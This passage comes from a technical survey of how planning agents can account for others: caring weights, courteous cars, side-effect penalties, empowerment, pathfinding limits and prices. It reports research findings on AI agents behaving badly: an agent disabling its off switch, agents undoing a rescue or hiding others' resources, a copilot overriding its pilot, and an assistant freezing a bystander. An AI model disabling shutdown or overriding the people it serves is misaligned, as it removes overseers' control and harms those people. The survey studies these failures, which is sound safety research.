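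The effect is stronger when users split a bill. Suppose four flatmates share a film service that costs 8 a month, so each pays 2. Another service would suit them just as well and costs 1. A flatmate who switched alone would save 1, but the other three would pay an extra 2 in total. With a caring weight a of 0.5, that extra 2 counts as 1 and cancels the saving, so nobody leaves and the group keeps paying eight times as much as it needs to. For n users, the worst ratio of the group's cost to the lowest possible cost is n/(1 − a), which grows without limit as a approaches 1.

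Care can also make good outcomes stable. The three short plans are an equilibrium for the caring programs too. In the linear congestion games above, the best equilibrium has a cost of at most 2/(1 + a) times the minimum, so with full care (a = 1) at least one equilibrium is optimal. Agents that can talk to each other might reach it, but caring alone does not ensure this.

The worst case improves when each user needs only one resource and all can choose from the same set, as when each user picks a machine to run a job. The worst ratio is then 4/(3 + a), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as a rises from 0 to 1. In this setting, whenever the total could be lower, some agent can reduce it by moving alone, so fully caring agents cannot get stuck above the minimum. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, by Hoefer and Skopalik, shows that altruistic agents often have no stable set of fixed plans, except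 when delays are linear, so they may never settle.

### Courtesy on the road

Researchers have also applied caring weights to self-driving cars. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that cars became more aggressive as their planners got better at predicting how people would react. A car that expects a human driver to brake can cut in front of them. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the car the objective of minimising

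own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost − human's cost in a comparison case)

where λ is the caring weight and costs cover safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the goal. The car only pays for inconvenience it causes. If a lorry is already holding the human driver up, that delay does not count against the car. Nor does the car gain anything by making the driver better off than in the comparison case.

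The car's behavior then depends on which alternative the human's outcome is compared with. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. Suppose a human driver wants to turn right into the path of the car, which is coming from the left. In the first two alternatives, the human could have turned at once, so a courteous car slows down and lets them go. In the third, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the car can go first and still count as courteous.

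In simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of a human. When the human was driving slightly faster, the car merged behind them instead. With a high enough λ, one car reversed to block another vehicle so that the human could pass undisturbed. The blocked vehicle had no weight in the car's objective. Sun and colleagues note that this behavior may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once is difficult.

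They also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They fitted two models, one with a courtesy term and one without, to 100 of 153 recorded lane changes on a California motorway, then compared the models' predictions for the other 53. The courtesy model's predictions were closer to the drivers' real paths. Testing on new data matters because adding a term almost always improves the fit to data the model has already seen. Still, a driver who leaves a larger gap also reduces their own risk of a crash, so the result does not prove that the drivers cared about others.

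The fitted value of λ was about 99,000, compared with 1 for the term that draws the car towards its target lane. These numbers depend partly on how the model measures each term, so the large λ does not show that the drivers were unusually kind. Sun and colleagues say that λ is difficult to set and that copying it from human drivers might not produce the behaviour we want from a car.

### Caring as an angle

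Social psychologists use a measure called social value orientation to describe how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. It expresses this as an angle φ, as in the formula that *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses for a car that meets a pedestrian:

cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other's outcome

At an angle of 0° the agent is purely selfish, at 45° it gives both outcomes equal weight, and at 90° it gives its own outcome no weight. Dividing by cos φ turns the formula into own outcome + tan φ × other's outcome, so for angles below 90° the caring weight is tan φ. In the experiment with the key, the agent would return the key at angles above about 0.6° and let the other agent go first at angles above 45°.

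In 2019, Schwarting and colleagues used this measure in controlling self-driving cars. According to *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023), their system estimated each human driver's angle and used it to predict the driver's actions. They tested it on merging and on left turns across oncoming traffic. The angle describes how considerate other drivers are likely to be, unlike λ in the courtesy model, which sets how considerate the car itself should be.

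*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) accepts that the measure helped to reproduce human driving, but criticises it for requiring a clean split between a driver's own outcome and other people's. Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it is unclear which term should include that benefit. A driver who brakes to avoid a crash may look generous or selfish depending on the modeller's choice.

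Later work also uses the angle to design the car's own behaviour. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between 0° and 90°. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) applies the measure to eco-driving and lets the designer set the car's angle. More recent research on social driving includes *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concerns how a car can infer whether others intend to yield.

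## Protecting the future options of agents whose goals are unknown

To apply a caring weight, an agent needs some estimate of what others want. A robot that tidies a shared workshop on Friday may not know who will use it on Monday or what they will want to build. It can still keep their options open, for example by leaving a drill in working order and within reach, because a drill is useful for many projects.

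Researchers developed most of the methods below for a related problem, in which a designer tells a robot to fetch a box and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward all measure what the acting agent could still do, while assistance by empowerment measures this for another person.

### Keeping situations within reach

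Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability R(x; y) of a state y from a state x is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

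penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states y. The agent then maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty.

Suppose a kitchen robot can stand in five places, and each of two jugs is either whole or broken, giving 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. If we set γ to 1, the penalty depends only on which states the robot can reach, not on how long it takes to reach them. While both jugs are whole, the robot can reach all 20 states, since it could break either jug. After it breaks one jug it can reach 10, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach 5, so the penalty is 0.75. An older approach penalises an agent only for being unable to return to the baseline. That penalty is 1 in both cases, so a robot that had already broken one jug would have no reason to spare the other.

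The penalty reduces the robot's total reward without forbidding any action, so a robot with a large enough reward for making an omelette will still break the eggs.

### Keeping other goals attainable

In attainable utility preservation, goals take the place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals it might have had. Q_i(s, a) is the most it could still expect to earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing on that step:

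penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

agent's reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

For example, if the agent could earn 10 on each of two goals after doing nothing, but 4 and 12 after some action, the penalty is 6 + 2 = 8. Dividing by 20 gives 0.4, so with λ = 0.5 the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.2.

The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five could be enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to connections between goals. Wedging a crate into a corner, for instance, hinders every goal that involves moving the crate.

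The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent cannot pursue any goal once it is switched off, so disabling the off switch increases what it can attain. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses, the agent disabled the switch. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes, such as unlocking a door that everybody needs. A high λ can even keep the agent from finishing its task. In these experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue anything else, so with λ above 1 it never went to the goal.

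*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the agent runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

### Leaving room for the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. The agent imagines that it will receive a second task, drawn at random, in the world as it leaves it. In each state s it earns an extra reward of

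β × D(s) × Σ F(i)·V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. V_i(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i starting from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues made every possible state an equally likely goal, and set β as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its current task.

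A designer who knew which tasks were likely could put that knowledge into F, and those tasks could be other people's. But V_i would still measure how well agent i could do them.

### Compared with what?

An agent that values keeping options open may try to stop other people from using things up. Suppose a flatmate is about to eat the last yoghurt, and the robot's next task is equally likely to be fetching a yoghurt or fetching the only spoon. If we ignore discounting, the robot's extra reward for each action is as follows.

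| Robot's action | Yoghurt task | Spoon task | Extra reward | Extra reward with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hides the yoghurt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaks the spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the robot gains 0.5 by hiding the flatmate's yoghurt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. To address this, they add a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The robot imagines a second agent that has followed this policy from the start, and earns the reward for a task only once both could have completed it. If the robot needs n steps and the imagined agent needs n′, the task is worth γ to the power of max(n, n′). In a deterministic world, this is the smaller of the two agents' values for the task. The imagined agent finds no yoghurt, so hiding it no longer earns the robot anything, while breaking the spoon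 still loses it 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world no policy earns more extra reward than the baseline policy.

They tested this on small grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can take the dish off the belt on its way to its goal. In the others, taking the quickest route means breaking a vase or pushing boxes where the agent can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (the other grids) per episode.

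| Extra reward for | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These 2020 tests show which incentives each rule creates in a tiny world. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

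The penalty methods depend on the baseline too. In the 2018 version of the sushi test, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt when the penalty compared the world with its starting state. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, the same comparison led an agent to block a pallet on its way to a person.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this but can cause a different problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. In the tests, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for just that step. The robot is then penalized for the rescue only once and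 has no reason to undo it.

The stepwise comparison may also give an agent no reason to clean up after itself. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to go back. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the start, which does give it a reason to close the door. But their 2020 tests did not include the vase on the belt, where this comparison had previously led agents to undo a rescue.

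Doing nothing may also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee would carry no penalty when compared with doing nothing. In a fishery, the standard might be staying in port or repeating last year's catch. A boat that catches as much as last year does harm only by the first standard.

### Options for whom?

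An agent that measures only its own options can make the same mistake as the tall kitchen agent in the previous section, which left the salt where the next cook could not easily reach it. It can also make the opposite mistake of overestimating the damage it has done. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a robot that leaves marks on a wall. Repainting would remove the marks, but the robot may need help with that. If it counted only what it could undo alone, it would treat the marks as permanent.

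Shared resources create a further difficulty because one agent can keep its own options open at others' expense. An agent that pockets the only key to a workshop can still enter and can return the key at any time. It has lost no options by its own measure, but everyone else is locked out. The three methods protect others best when the damage is the same for everyone, as with a broken machine.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

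An agent can also estimate another's prospects by asking how well it would do in their position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, add this to Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns the value Q(s, a) of each action from experience. The agent first learns these values for itself. It then constructs an imaginary state in which it has swapped places with the other agent, and looks up the best value it could expect there. Finally, it learns a second set of values, which it uses to choose its actions, from the target

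β × [r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) × γ·max Q(s′ swapped, a′)

where r is its own reward, s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. β is a selfishness weight. At 1 the agent cares only about itself, and at 0.5 it gives both sides equal weight, like a caring weight of 1.

In one test, a robot and a human share nine batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 to them, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4, but a split of five and four is worth 7.4 in total. Less selfish robots left more batteries for the human, and β = 0.5 produced the most equal outcomes. In another test, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can injure the other in a collision. More selfish robots injured the cat more often, which removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots took longer to learn, but eventually survived without hurting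 the cat.

The projection worked here because the other agent's needs resembled the robot's; Bussmann and colleagues had given the human and the robot the same values for batteries. They note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket, which does nothing for a cat, and that people disagree about food. An empathic robot could therefore keep a socket free for a cat that cannot use it. The robot also has to know where the other agent is, and in these tests the program supplied the cat's position even when the robot could not see the cat.

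### Widening another person's options

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here A is a sequence of T actions and S_T is the state in which it ends. I is their mutual information, meaning how much the actions reveal about the end state, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. When every action has a certain result, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Eight reachable states give 3 bits and four give 2. The assistant's reward is

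ordinary reward + c × the human's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on the human's options. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the human, and two lead to the same place. Opening the small door adds nothing to the human's options, and opening both doors to the same place adds no more than opening one. This measure could also handle the example of the salt on the top shelf, provided the robot knows how high the next cook can reach.

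Du and colleagues compared this empowerment assistant with one that tries to infer the person's goal. In a simulated grid, four blocks surrounded a person, and the assistant could move the blocks. When the goal-inferring assistant considered only two possible goals and one was correct, it always succeeded and took 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from its list, it succeeded in 55% of trials. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach, and the person then waited beside the block without giving any further clue. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but needed 4.8 steps.

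They also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot. Adding a rough estimate of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the average landing success rate from 17% to 33%. When c was too high, however, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing, although it was the pilot's goal, left the craft with nowhere else to go.

Empowerment also does not account for which options a person has. Krakovna and colleagues point out that replacing the sushi on the belt with a vase could leave empowerment unchanged, even though a hungry customer would be worse off.

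### When helping one person shuts out another

An assistant that protects its user's options may reduce other people's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team has trouble finding one. They built small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes, and measured how often an assistant trained to help the user left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would. Each figure covers 100 layouts.

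| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, the assistant that served the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated these movements as noise. The other assistant's calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so that assistant had less reason to interfere.

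The baseline affects these figures too. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box that blocks the way. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that acts randomly, which would sometimes move the box. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing by comparison.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Across these layouts, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. The sum weights both people equally, and Yang and colleagues say there is no obvious right answer about whom to favour. With many bystanders,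 the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

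## Treating other agents' needs as limits on one's own plan

Caring weights and penalties for lost options both count harm to others against a plan, so an agent with enough to gain will still do the harm. A limit rules out the harmful plans altogether. If a neighbour needs the shared drill from two to three o'clock, an agent that treats this as a limit considers only plans that leave the drill free for that hour, and picks the one that suits it best.

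For a resource with capacity C, a set of plans fits together if at every time t

agent 1's use at t + agent 2's use at t + … ≤ C

Each agent can use at most the resource's capacity, C, minus whatever the others are using at that moment. For fuel, the limit applies to total use rather than use at each moment. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2016), in *Compliant Conditions for Polynomial Time Approximation of Operator Counts*, give this version for two agents and note that an agent can also use it to block another's plan. To let the plan succeed, the agent must stay within the capacity of every shared resource, but to block it, the agent only needs to exhaust one.

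The condition does not settle who has to give way. It also requires the agent to know what the others will use, and when.

### Asking about other agents' plans

An agent that knows nothing about others' plans has to prepare for everything they might do. Li, Durfee and Shin, in *Multiagent Planning for Agents with Internal Execution Resource Constraints*, studied agents that cannot prepare for that much, as when a driver cannot watch the road, the mirror and the dashboard all at once. Each agent is limited by its own capacity to watch and react, not by a resource it shares with others. But their protocol addresses what to ask the other agents, which also matters when agents share a resource.

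Each agent first lists the situations that could arise, given everything the others can do, and prepares a response to each danger. If the responses exceed its capacity, it picks a situation that depends on another agent's choice and asks that agent what it would do. It drops any responses the answer makes unnecessary, and keeps asking until the rest fit or it has no questions left. An agent that later removes an action from its plan informs everyone who asked about that action.

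The agent asks another agent "what would you do in this situation?", which the other agent can answer by looking at its own plan. The answer to "will you do this?" would also depend on whether the situation arises, which the other agent may not know.

Li and colleagues tested the protocol in 402 randomly generated settings with up to ten agents each. The share of agents that could fit in all their responses rose from 12% before any questions were asked to 43% afterwards. Questions about situations close to the starting point were the most useful, removing 2.4 actions each on average, compared with 0.26 for questions in random order. A more elaborate rule, which estimated how much capacity each answer would free, removed only 0.76. Results varied widely between settings, and the protocol relies on agents being willing to answer truthfully.

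### Predicting other agents' plans

People rarely announce their plans in advance, so a robot that works near them may have to guess what they will do. *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation* (Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner for this situation and a test of it in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where a human commander and a robot both treat casualties and share two medical kits.

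The robot starts with a list of goals the commander might have. It watches the commander's first few actions, updates the probability of each goal and works out the best plan for reaching it. It then combines these plans into a resource profile, which gives the probability that the commander will be using a kit at each time step. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a plan that uses the kit in steps 7 to 12, and a 30% chance of one that uses it in steps 10 to 15. The profile is then 0.7 for steps 7 to 9, 1 for steps 10 to 12 and 0.3 for steps 13 to 15. (The planner's own formula also takes the length of each plan into account.)

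The robot chooses the plan that minimises

k₁ × cost of its plan + k₂ × overlap with the profile − k₃ × chance that the kit is where the plan needs it

where the k's are weights set by the designer. In this form, overlap is still only a cost. The designer can turn it into a limit by requiring the overlap to be zero. In the example, the robot could then not touch the kit from step 7 to step 15, even though the commander will probably not need it in the last three steps.

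Chakraborti and colleagues show three kinds of behaviour in a case where the robot expects the commander to use the nearer kit in steps 7 to 12. When the robot plans 12 steps ahead, it compromises by fetching the more distant kit. When it plans further ahead, it predicts that the commander will carry the nearer kit to the robot's room, so it waits and uses that kit afterwards. If the robot can talk, it can also negotiate. It plans to borrow the nearer kit and return it, and asks the commander not to use it from step 7 to step 9.

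They then ran 360 randomly generated problems. The table shows how the results changed with the number of steps the robot could plan ahead.

| Steps ahead | Average cost of the robot's plan | How often a real conflict occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 53.3% |
| 13 | 5.6 | 11.9% |
| 16 | 4.5 | 6.6% |

When the robot planned only 10 steps ahead, it did no better than the ordinary least-effort plan, with the same effort and the same conflict rate. With 16 steps, it saved effort and stayed out of the commander's way. However, the estimated chance that a kit would be where the robot needed it fell from 100% to 25% per step, because the plan depended on where the commander would leave things. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of steps planned.

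### Reserving places on a map

Path finding for many robots is the most thoroughly studied use of limits. The resource is a cell at a given time, such as cell 3 at time 2, and only one robot can occupy it. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots in neighbouring cells may not swap places in a single step, since they would have to pass through each other.

Planning for all agents at once quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. Silver (2005), in *Cooperative Pathfinding*, estimates that n agents on a map of 32 by 32 cells have about 10³ⁿ possible arrangements, or 10³⁰ for ten agents. He plans for one agent at a time and records each route in a reservation table, which lists the cells that are taken and when. Later agents treat those cells as blocked at those times. This is called prioritised planning when the agents plan in a fixed order of importance.

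This example is adapted from *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018). A corridor has cells 1 to 5 in a row, with a one-cell bay beside cell 3. Robot A starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5. Robot B starts in cell 3 and has to reach cell 2.

If A plans first, it drives straight through and reserves one cell for each time step. B then finds the shortest route that avoids these reservations.

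| Time | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 1 | cell 2 | bay |
| 2 | cell 3 | bay |
| 3 | cell 4 | cell 3 |
| 4 | cell 5 | cell 2 |

B now needs four steps instead of the one it would have needed alone. But if B plans first, it takes that one step and stays in cell 2, directly in front of A. Since B has reserved cell 2 from then on, A has no route.

It is easy to try both orders with two robots, but ten robots have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Some problems have no order that works. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) gives an example in which two robots have to swap places.

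A smaller version has three cells in a row and a bay beside the middle one. Robot A has to get from cell 1 to cell 3, and robot B from cell 3 to cell 1. Whichever robot plans first drives straight across in two steps, and the other cannot reach the bay in time. Both could arrive if the first robot waited one step while the other pulled into the bay, but in prioritised planning a robot never waits for one with lower priority.

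### Letting conflicts decide the limits

*Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that does not need an order. Conflict-based search starts by giving every robot its shortest route, ignoring the others. When two routes collide, it creates two branches, each of which bars one of the two robots from that cell at that time. In each branch, it then finds the barred robot a new shortest route that respects this limit. The search always continues from the branch with the lowest total travel time, and it stops when that branch has no collisions.

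The table shows one branch for the two robots that have to swap places. M is the middle cell, and each route lists the robot's positions starting at time 0.

| New limit | Robot A | Robot B | Total steps | Next collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, M, 3 | 3, M, 1 | 4 | Both in M at time 1 |
| A may not be in M at time 1 | 1, 1, M, 3 | 3, M, 1 | 5 | They swap cells between times 1 and 2 |
| B may not make that move | 1, 1, M, 3 | 3, M, M, 1 | 6 | Both in M at time 2 |
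| B may not be in M at time 2 | 1, 1, M, 3 | 3, M, bay, M, 1 | 7 | None |

In the last row, B could also wait in cell 3 and still arrive at time 4, but it would then collide with A. When several routes are equally short, the search selects the one with the fewest collisions.

Seven steps is the lowest possible total. *Conflict-Based Search for Connected Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2020) explains why the method cannot miss the best solution. Two robots can never occupy the same cell at the same time, so every valid solution satisfies at least one of the two limits and remains in at least one branch.

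This guarantee can require a lot of computation. Before the search can accept a total of 7, it has to rule out every branch with a total of 4, 5 or 6, and each further collision can double the number of branches. Ma and colleagues tested several methods on 20-by-20 grids, with one minute per problem. The success rate of conflict-based search fell towards zero as they added robots.

Priority-based search is a proposed compromise. When two robots collide, it gives one priority over the other, and it reverses that choice if it leads to a dead end. In the grid problems that all the compared methods could solve, its total travel time was never more than 4% above the minimum, while a fixed order was more than 5% above it and often much worse. On a large video-game map, it planned routes for 600 robots in 35 seconds on a laptop, but the robots in that test disappeared when they arrived, so they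 could not block others afterward. Priority-based search also cannot solve the swapping problem, because it still has to end with one robot ranked above the other.

### Robots that have arrived

Robot B caused trouble in the five-cell corridor by finishing early. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. Of the priority rules they tested, giving priority to the robots with the shortest trips had the lowest success rate, because these robots tended to arrive first and then stand in the way.

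A designer can prevent this through the layout. Ma and colleagues call a map well-formed if every robot can wait at its start or goal forever without blocking the others, as when each parking space is off the main aisle. Any order then works, because each robot can stay at its start until all the robots ahead of it have arrived. This layout guarantees that every robot arrives, but it can be slow, because in the worst case the robots travel one at a time.

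When the layout is fixed, the planner can rule out routes instead. The prioritised planner in *Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2021) never sends a robot through another robot's goal. This rule keeps goals from becoming obstacles, but in the five-cell corridor it would leave robot A with no route, since A has to pass through cell 2.

In Silver's method, agents keep cooperating after they reach their goals. Each agent reserves only its next few steps, then plans again. An agent isn't penalized for waiting at its goal, so it stays there if it can, but it moves aside when another agent has reserved the cell. The planning order also changes over time, so each agent sometimes plans first. On cluttered maps of 32 by 32 cells with 100 agents, fewer than 2% of agents failed to arrive within 100 turns when they planned 16 steps ahead. Under the usual method in video games at the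 time, agents ignored distant agents and found a new route whenever they were about to collide, and about 20% failed to arrive on crowded maps.

In a warehouse, a robot that delivers one shelf soon has to fetch another. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) therefore measures throughput, the number of goals the whole fleet reaches in a given period. A robot waiting for a new goal may still have to make way for others, and *FICO* (2025) lets a robot leave its goal temporarily.

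### Social laws

A social law is a rule that applies every day, whatever the agents are doing, while a reservation shows only what is taken today. Li and colleagues mention driving on the right as a restriction that removes some dangers before anyone has to plan for them. A driver who follows it does not need to know where the oncoming car is going.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of social laws for artificial agents in the 1990s. In their account, a useful law must prevent collisions while leaving every agent able to reach each goal it might have, provided that the others also obey the law. A law requiring all robots to stand still, for example, would prevent collisions but also keep the robots from reaching goals that require them to move.

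Suppose six robots share a ring of six cells, and each needs to visit various cells to collect parcels. If the law requires every robot to move one cell clockwise at every step, the robots never collide, and each passes every cell within six steps. They need no reservations or messages. However, a robot whose parcel is one cell behind it has to travel five cells forward to get there, and it cannot stop for a longer job.

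Finding such a law is hard because it has to prevent conflicts while leaving every goal within reach. On the ring, a robot in any of the six cells can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or wait, which makes 18 combinations of cell and action. A law can permit or forbid each combination, so there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible laws even if they depend only on the robot's own position. The designer has to check each candidate against every goal and everything the law lets the other robots do. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time.

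### Avoiding responsibility for failure

Agents can sometimes work out limits for themselves without laws or communication. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) bases these limits on what an agent could later be responsible for. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted exactly as they did. It anticipates this responsibility if its plan would make it passively responsible for the outcome under at least one combination of the other agents' possible actions.

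Suppose two robots each stand next to a different table, and the goal is to lift both tables. Neither robot can achieve this alone. If the first robot does nothing and the second lifts its table, the goal fails and the first robot could have prevented that. If the first robot lifts its table, it could not have prevented any failure that follows. Lifting is therefore its only plan without anticipated responsibility, and the same is true for the second robot. If both robots avoid anticipated responsibility, they will lift both tables.

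Parker and colleagues prove that whenever a goal is achievable and every agent chooses a plan for which it anticipates no passive responsibility for failure, the agents achieve the goal.

But such plans do not always exist. In another example, two cars approach a junction and collide if both move at the same time. If the only goal is to avoid a collision, each car can stay put. If the goal is for both cars to cross safely, each car risks being responsible for failure whatever it plans. Whichever moment a car chooses, the other might choose the same one, and the first car could have avoided the crash by going earlier or later. A car that never moves is also responsible if the other crosses safely. The cars need a tie-breaker, such as a law requiring drivers to give way to traffic from the right.

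The method also ignores probability, so a very unlikely mishap counts as much as a likely one. Even checking whether a given plan carries anticipated passive responsibility is NP-complete.

### Limits compared with weights

Limits protect a neighbour's small need even when the agent would gain much more by ignoring it. Suppose the neighbour would lose 3 without the drill and the agent would gain 100 by using it. An agent with a caring weight of 1 takes the drill, but an agent that treats the neighbour's booking as a limit leaves it. The second agent only needs to know when the neighbour will use the drill. It does not have to compare its own gains with the neighbour's losses, which was a serious difficulty with caring weights.

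In the same example, respecting the limit means leaving the drill alone, which lowers the total by 97, even though the neighbour might have been glad to wait. Fixed priorities cause smaller losses of this kind. In one problem from Ma and colleagues, the best solution lets one robot go first at one crossing and another go first at a later one. Its arrival times add up to 48 steps, while any fixed order gives at least 49.

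Limits can also rule out every plan. The three agents at the shared bridge need seven time units of use in total, but its two places offer only six in the first three time steps. If all three had to finish by then, no set of plans would meet every deadline. An agent that used weights would still have a least bad plan, but a planner that used only limits would report failure.

Someone must also decide which claims become limits. If reservations are free, an agent may book more than it needs, just as a programmer may keep a file locked while at lunch. Auctions for paths discourage overbooking by making agents pay for what they reserve.

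Designers can combine the two approaches. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) describes a method by Han and Yu that discourages robots from using cells on routes already planned for others, which spreads traffic across the map without closing those cells. The search-and-rescue planner can require zero overlap with some people's profiles and minimise overlap with the rest. A hospital robot could then keep out of a lift whenever an emergency team might need it, but share it with visitors if the stairs would take too long.

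## Allocating the resource by prices and payments

When reservations are free, agents tend to book more than they need. A price gives them a reason to leave the resource to someone who values it more, even if they do not know who that is.

Suppose a street has two charging points and three drivers, who value a night's charge at 5, 3 and 2. If the price is below 2, all three want a charging point. If it is above 3, at most one does. At any price between 2 and 3, only the two drivers who value a charge most want one. Each of them pays at least the 2 that the third driver loses by going without, so they take that loss into account without knowing anything about the third driver.

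### From a shared limit to a price

De Nijs (2019), in *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, studies agents that affect each other only through the resources they share. The planner wants to maximise

V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

where Vᵢ is the total reward agent i can expect from its policy. As in the previous section, total use must stay within the capacity C at every time t, but here the limit applies to expected use, which is useᵢ(t) for agent i. Because of the limit, no agent can settle its plan without considering the others. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price p(t) for each time step, so that each agent maximises

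Vᵢ − Σ p(t) × useᵢ(t)

An agent can account for the price of the resource on its own by subtracting it from the reward of every action that uses the resource, then planning as usual. If electricity is expensive at six in the evening and free at three in the morning, an electric car will charge at three unless its owner needs it sooner.

To find the prices, the planner announces a first guess, adds up how much the agents would use, and adjusts:

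new p(t) = p(t) + η × (total use at t − C)

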